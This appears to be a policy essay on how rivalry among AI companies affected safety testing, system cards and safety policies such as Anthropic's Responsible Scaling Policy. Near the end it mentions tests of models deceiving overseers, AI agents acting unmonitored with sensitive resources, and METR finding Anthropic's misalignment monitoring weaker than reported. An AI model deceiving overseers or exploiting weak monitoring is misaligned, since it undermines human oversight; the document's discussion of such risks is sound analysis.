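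The New York Times also published part of an email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He wrote it during the rush that followed ChatGPT, so it is fairly direct evidence that competition influenced one manager's thinking. But Microsoft had another reason to release early. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, said that month that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and have to test it with people. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this approach as testing "in the wild". A company that believed in public testing might have released an unfinished chatbot even without a rival, though probably not so quickly. Public testing also works only if the mistakes are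 small enough to correct afterwards.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, wrote that the launch might have drawn some attention away from Google. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI knew Google was about to show a model with similar abilities and chose the date for this purpose.

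One source said that OpenAI gave its teams nine days for safety assessments and that some people worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models at their request, despite objections from commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. The same source said that OpenAI had not fully finished or verified the tests by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

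The Washington Post had described the shortened testing in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. It cited three people, one of whom said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A representative of the team that tested for catastrophic risks, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had afterwards decided not to work that way again, he said.

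He also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. The team had rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived. In April, Murati and other leaders had agreed that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested, which could have kept the launch on schedule. But the plan would work only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a serious problem.

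One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that, after the launch, a researcher found that GPT-4o might be a "high" risk for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI had rated it "medium", and its rules barred it from releasing a model rated "high". The company said that the later tests used a flawed method and that its own rating was right. It also denied that Google had influenced the launch date, saying that it decides when to release a model based only on its internal safety and readiness processes.

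A member of the testing team confirmed that OpenAI compressed the testing, so this is close to certain. The claim that Google was the cause comes from anonymous sources, but their account explains why OpenAI launched one day before the conference and why Murati refused a kind of request she had granted before. GPT-4o is therefore the best-documented case in which a specific event at a rival reduced the time for safety testing. Nobody has published the schedule OpenAI would otherwise have followed, so the amount of time lost is less clear.

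In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had cut months of planned testing to one week to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The allegation about testing resembles the earlier press reports, so on its own it adds little evidence of what happened.

### o1 and OpenAI's investors

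In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed to release it almost as soon as training ended, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was trying to raise up to $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation. Many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready, and some employees thought it was not safe enough, but Altman overruled them.

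OpenAI released only a less capable preview of o1 and a smaller version for mathematics and programming. Even so, the team that makes finished models more helpful and safer was still working on o1 weeks after the release, though it normally finishes that work beforehand. OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely.

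If the account is right, rivalry affected the decision because Altman wanted to convince investors that OpenAI had the best models. But only one anonymous source described this motive, and Altman might also have wanted customers to have the product early because he thought it was good enough. The evidence is therefore weaker than for GPT-4o, where several people connected the release date with Google.

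### Shorter testing at OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that the company used to allow months.

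By comparison, OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. One person said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. If so, a few days of the same kind of testing would have missed them. Another person, who knew about the testing of the forthcoming o3 model, called the new, faster pace "a recipe for disaster".

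Some testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, and then kept working on the model. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson pointed it to OpenAI's newly updated safety policy.

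When OpenAI released o3 that month, the evaluation group METR wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for carrying out tasks, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. METR expected that more effort would have revealed better performance. A hurried tester may therefore conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it can.

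The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests is strong, since it comes from eight people and a named outside tester, but the evidence about why is weaker. The Financial Times linked the change to competition, but the person who predicted disaster said that OpenAI wanted the model out faster "because there is more demand for it". Demand is hard to separate from competition, since customers who have to wait can go elsewhere. Automation could also explain part of the change, as OpenAI says, and a company that updates its models every few months can reuse earlier tests. GPT-4 is also an unusually demanding comparison, because it was a large advance and OpenAI had less experience testing such models at the time.

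### Late and missing system cards

A company can also save time by releasing a model before it publishes the system card. Three companies did this or published no card at all for models they released in 2025:

| Model | Release | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March | April | It had tested the model, and a report was coming |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April | None | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
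| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest breach of a promise. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on April 2, 2025 that more information was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still published none. Google had given earlier Gemini models to British government testers, but it did not tell Nolan and Kahn whether it had given this one to British or American testers. It published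 a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

OpenAI had been late too, publishing the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool itself. It then released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model did not advance the frontier. Skipping the card is reasonable if the model adds no new dangers, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and outsiders need test results to check it.

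Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, one day after an earlier version had praised Hitler on the social network X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for launching it without a model card, the document in which developers report safety results. The critics worked for competitors, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a card, but anyone could check that xAI's was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card with some results in August.

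A late card leaves customers and independent researchers without the test results when they know least about the model, though none of this shows that a company skipped tests. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and to dominate had become more prevalent. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the failures meant companies were "clearly releasing models too quickly" to compete.

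Their explanation is plausible, but no insider has said that a rival's launch made Google or xAI postpone a card. The promises were voluntary, so a company that broke them faced little more than criticism. The political climate had also changed. The Trump administration had cancelled a Biden-era order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February to put growth ahead of safety. Even a company with no close competitor might have neglected paperwork that nobody enforced. These cases occurred during intense rivalry, but they are weak evidence that rivalry was the cause.

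### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, a few days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told chief executive Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company was also about to close a multibillion-dollar investment round, and competitors were hurrying out their own models, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Amodei.

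The testers offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours so that Anthropic could keep its release date. Amodei says he answered, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

Rivals and investors were pressing Anthropic much as they had pressed OpenAI the year before, and the staff were just as ready to go without sleep, but the person in charge made a different decision. Competition evidently doesn't determine such decisions on its own. However, the story comes largely from Amodei and makes his company look good. The delay also put little money at risk. Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $2 billion a year, so even losing every sale for a week would have cost it under $40 million.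 And because the tests ended well, the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if they had confirmed the danger and the model had needed months of further work.

### Cases from 2026

The rumour that set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort led the company to use a new model sooner, but not to release one sooner. Rivals can also undo the effect of a company's refusal. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the US government retaliated against Anthropic for limiting military and surveillance uses of its models. OpenAI says that it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say that its agreement leaves a lot of room for military use. These events show that a customer who dislikes one company's limits may quickly find another supplier, which makes those limits harder to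 keep, but they don't show that OpenAI lowered its own standards to win the contract.

Outside testers seem to have had better access to OpenAI's models by 2026 than when METR complained about o3. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI says it arranged independent tests of skills such as hacking and deceiving overseers, and gave testers early checkpoints. METR (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI let it test the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, read the model's unedited reasoning, and gave it a version OpenAI called "railfree". However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, and better access may not mean more time. In September OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The shortening of testing in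 2024 and 2025 may therefore not have continued.

### What departing employees have said

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured to this work over four years. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited sources who said the team never received the promised amount.

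Leike was well placed to know how much compute his team got. He complained that products came before safety, which competition could explain, but so could the wish to earn money from a popular chatbot. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, though he had criticised OpenAI publicly before then. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, spoke more directly about release dates, describing a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet them.

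Kahn and colleagues reported in October 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned within six months. Their departures do not show how carefully the company tested its models, since people also leave for better jobs or because colleagues have left. But losing them would have made hurried testing harder to do well. Some remaining employees told Fortune they hoped for less conflict now that the people they considered too worried about safety were leaving. If many shared that view, the departures may also have weakened opposition to the next early release.

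Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote in his resignation post, quoted in The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), that neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. A company that thinks its own method is safer can use this reasoning to justify hurrying.

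Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing ahead.

His statement that he saw no compromise is credible because it weakens his own case. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and companies don't usually decide during pretraining how long to test a finished model. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he is unlikely to have been exaggerating for money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

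Some current employees have expressed similar worries. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). Hubinger and Clark had more to lose by speaking publicly than former employees did, so their doubts are hard to dismiss as resentment. Neither said that his company had skipped a test or brought forward a release because of a rival.

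## How do companies' safety policies allow for what rivals do?

A company that writes a safety policy has to decide whether it will keep its rules if competitors follow looser ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a promise that could have lost them the lead. By 2026 OpenAI had left its promise out of its stated principles and Anthropic had withdrawn its own.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

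In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more drastic promise, to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to general AI and help it instead. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, and it would settle the terms in "case-by-case agreements". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company still cited the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

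OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, and the clause does not appear in the principles it published in April 2026. In those principles, Altman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean halting its own research even when no rival is ahead, which the charter never required. But Altman did not say what would trigger such a halt, and the new wording does not oblige OpenAI to give up its own attempt. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared the old and new documents and concluded that the company was less concerned with AGI than it used to be.

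In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the clause. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had stopped repeating the clause without formally withdrawing it. A later OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, may help explain why. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman argued that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Two leading projects joining forces, as the charter envisaged, would concentrate power. This is a serious objection to the clause, though it also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

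### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. The policy set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models advanced faster than its safeguards.

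The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

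Anthropic's promise to pause was therefore conditional well before the company removed it, but some employees had made it sound firmer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course.

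Anthropic's policy did lead to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 the company activated the third safety level, ASL-3, because it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. The level required filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security around the model. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at this level, and it did not mention rivals. The change illustrates a weakness of any voluntary policy, since a company can comply by rewriting the standard.

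### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer carry out safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

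Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It also said that the US government was putting competitiveness ahead of safety, and that some of the safeguards it might eventually need were more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

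Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had been pushing for the change for about a year, thought the promise had also made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause, possibly for years. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capability, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

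Competition was one of several reasons for Anthropic's safety decision, but the company itself cited it, which is unusually direct evidence that rivals affected the decision. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept some unilateral commitments. It must maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a list of nonbinding safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Most of the stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry.

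### Anthropic's "Commitments Related to Competitors"

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' actions change what Anthropic must do. Two of them apply only once a "highly capable" model exists or is near. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model can qualify if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also qualify if AI progress reaches twice its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model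 by 9, a doubled year would multiply them by 81. Anthropic says the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. A model would also not qualify by being good at designing weapons.

Under its safety policy, if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the policy may require it to give up its lead for safety, but not to fall behind its competitors. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as "soon" and "significant".

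Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It must then match or exceed their overall level of protection before it proceeds. This duty doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument. Even if they all could, Anthropic might struggle to get strong evidence of it, because companies keep many of their safeguards secret.

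The remaining commitment applies at any capability level. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

These rules are attractive in theory. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can sustain a slowdown if each can see what the others are doing and will match their restraint. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals means they lose less ground by being careful. But Anthropic has no duty to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when it would be under the most pressure to hurry. Since version 3.1 of its policy, in April, Anthropic has said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its leaders.

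If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Version 3.2 of the policy also let the Trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers.

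The conditions may soon matter in practice, since Anthropic has warned investors that it may be close to the threshold for accelerated progress. Its best model is level with OpenAI's, so it would have trouble claiming a significant lead.

### One model under three versions of the policy

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that can automate AI research well enough to count as highly capable. The safeguards need four more months, and a rival is two months from a similar model. Anthropic's obligations would depend on the version of the policy and on how careful the rival is:

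| Version | The rival has strong safeguards | The rival has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Wait four months | Wait four months, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (2024) | Wait four months | Wait at first, but may lower its safeguards once the rival is about to reach the threshold |
| 3.4 (2026) | Wait until its protection matches the rival's, if all other close competitors are careful too | No duty to wait, but must report the risk and its reasons for going ahead |

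The 2023 policy had no separate threshold for automated research, so the first row gives its rule for any model that lacked the safeguards its capabilities required.

Against a careless rival, Anthropic would have waited the full four months under the original policy and fallen two months behind. Under version 2.0, it would have waited at most two months before the exception became available. In a race this close, Anthropic had given up most of the protection by 2024, and version 3.0 removed the rest. But under version 2.0 it could use the exception only if its model added little to the danger. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if that adds a good deal of risk.

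If the nearest rival were instead a year behind, version 3.4 would require Anthropic to wait all four months, as the older versions did.

If Anthropic's model could help experts develop novel biological weapons but could not automate research, neither duty to delay would apply, however large the company's lead. Anthropic would have to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, but it would not have to wait for the stronger security it recommends to the industry.

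### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI added an exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

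OpenAI could not yet use this exception in the invented case, because its rival is still two months from releasing anything. It would have to finish its safeguards before release, so its written rule is stricter than Anthropic's in this case. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents a downward spiral. If two companies had the same clause and one lowered its safeguards to just above the other's, the less protective company could not use the clause to go lower. However, the exception lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless competitor's, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

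Google DeepMind made some of its safeguards conditional a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain measures as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little good unless all the relevant companies adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others followed. This drew far less criticism than Anthropic's change, probably because Google had never made such a stark promise to pause.

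Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, a model's risk rating depends partly on what rivals' models can do, because Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe. Once a competitor's model offers the same help, Meta could give its own model a lower risk rating without any special exception. SpaceXAI inherited a framework that xAI published in August 2025, with fixed numerical targets. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Such a target stays the same when a competitor does worse, but it covers only what the test measures.

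### Would the least careful developer set the pace?

Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it, and on how they would behave once it stopped. In the earlier example of two companies with different methods, the overall risk was 12.5%. If the safer company pauses long enough to lose and its rival changes nothing, the risk rises to the rival's 20%. The pause reduces the overall risk only if the rival, under less pressure, takes enough extra care to bring its risk below 12.5%.

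In Gan's model, by contrast, the companies are equally careful, so one company's restraint lowers the overall risk. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if Anthropic is considerably safer than its rivals. It may be, but founders tend to believe their own companies are safer, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

The case against a pause of a month or two is weaker than the case against one lasting years, which Karnofsky thought the highest security standards might require. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly when its models fell behind in the third quarter of 2026, so a company can evidently trail for a few months without losing its customers or its place in safety research.

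People also disagree about how others would react to a pause. Williams and Freund argue that it would credibly signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and could prompt governments or other companies to act. Karnofsky expects the evidence to remain ambiguous for a long time, so that an early pause would look like a false alarm. He adds that some companies just behind the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint. A company that wants to race whatever the others do will not respond to an offer to slow down together.

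Karnofsky chose not to name these companies, so outsiders cannot check his claim. It does not seem to apply to every leading rival. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, which implies that each saw some value in slowing down together. Williams and Freund conclude that if Anthropic thinks the problem is one of collective action, it should campaign harder for strong rules than it has.

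No frontier company has tried a long and costly pause on its own, so the predictions on both sides remain untested. The argument against pausing alone is strongest against a promise to stop for years whatever happens. It is much weaker against shorter delays, or against a promise to pause unless a careless rival is about to catch up. Anthropic's policy before February 2026 was roughly that last kind of promise.

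### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz thinks it did. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and he does not argue that it should have paused just because it had said it would. But people had relied on the promise when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and he expects them to trust its next promise less. He would call the new rules intentions, not commitments. He also fears that Anthropic's reasoning will encourage companies that never wanted to slow down.

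Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts part of this. Thomas considers the new policy an improvement. But he says much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

Mowshowitz is less persuasive when he says the new standard is only as responsible as the least responsible major rival. Anthropic must match competitors only when all its close competitors can make a strong case for safety. If one cannot, the appendix sets no standard, which is a better reason for concern.

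Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They thought that keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have given the company a motive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, and more published information. They still wanted more unilateral commitments, such as requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Many other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund's main worry about other companies was that they would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

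Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The company delayed a training run later in the year, so it has shown some restraint without a fixed commitment.

### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Chris Painter of METR liked the plan for public risk reports but thought the change showed that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He told TIME that without fixed thresholds there might be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic or an outside reviewer can still use a Risk Report to warn of the danger, but only if they recognise it and describe it candidly.

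In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR examined the argument with access to unpublished material and found, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) said in May that it had updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

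Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covered automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment in high-stakes settings (AI systems pursuing harmful aims of their own while people rely on them heavily). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists some uncomfortable topics in it, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once it no longer had to pause after an unwelcome finding.

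On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

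The review shows that outside access can reveal weaknesses that readers of the public report would miss. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a review, because the requirement applies only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. METR also has no power to delay a model, and it did not publish its judgement about July until October.

If the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, that protection will weaken as the models improve. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if its safeguards were not ready before the models became more dangerous. Now it must report the danger, but whether it must also wait depends largely on its competitors. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so a future report could wrongly describe the risk as still low.

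## Can competition make AI companies safer?

A company can also gain from being more careful than its rivals, if employees, customers or governments reward it. Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic has used such rewards to make the whole industry safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". This is his main justification for competing at the frontier while warning about the dangers of AI.

### Amodei's argument

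*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways good practice can spread. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals who want to hire them have to offer something similar. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Customers and the media sometimes add to the pressure.

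Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins his company because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks this is a powerful way to counteract it.

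Amodei also concedes "a real tension". A leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. In a hypothetical example, the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If rivals copied its safety practices, the risk would fall by a quarter, to 15%. If the extra competition then raised the risk by a third, it would return to 20%. The argument works only if rivals copy many of Anthropic's safety practices and Anthropic speeds them up only a little.

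Nobody can measure either effect directly because there is no AI industry without Anthropic to compare with. But outsiders can check whether rivals adopted Anthropic's practices and whether they had other reasons to.

### Safety policies and the laws that followed

OpenAI published a safety policy in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025.

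The timing fits Amodei's theory, but governments were pressing for the same thing. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. METR, under an earlier name, had also promoted the idea. Anthropic's working example probably helped, but other companies might well have written something similar without it.

Something similar happened with safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic introduced stronger ones in May 2025, and OpenAI applied comparable ones to a new product, ChatGPT agent, in July. OpenAI had already warned in the spring that its models were close to its own threshold for biological risk, so the two companies may again have been working independently.

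California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, made the voluntary practice a legal duty. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The California law also had origins in SB 1047, an earlier bill in which the same author, Scott Wiener, had tried to require safety plans, and in a recommendation for more transparency from experts Newsom had appointed. Still, it was easier for legislators to require what the leading companies were already doing.

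The law leaves companies to write their own rules and lets them change those rules if they explain why. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Rivals were less willing to copy Anthropic's support for regulation. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a panel of outside experts grading AI companies urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. Companies can also copy each other's retreats on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the panel's later finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic did not always set the example, since Google had made some of its safeguards depend on what other companies did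 a year before Anthropic made a similar change.

### Research and recruits

Safety research spreads between AI companies more easily than restraint does. In October 2023 Anthropic published work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a language model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. OpenAI had applied the technique to GPT-4 by June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its own models the next month. Independent researchers had published similar work shortly before Anthropic, so the technique's spread can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

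Companies rarely lose sales by publishing safety research, and researchers like to publish. It is less clear how much this research protects the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that its reviewers doubted the industry's reliance on looking inside models and monitoring their reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

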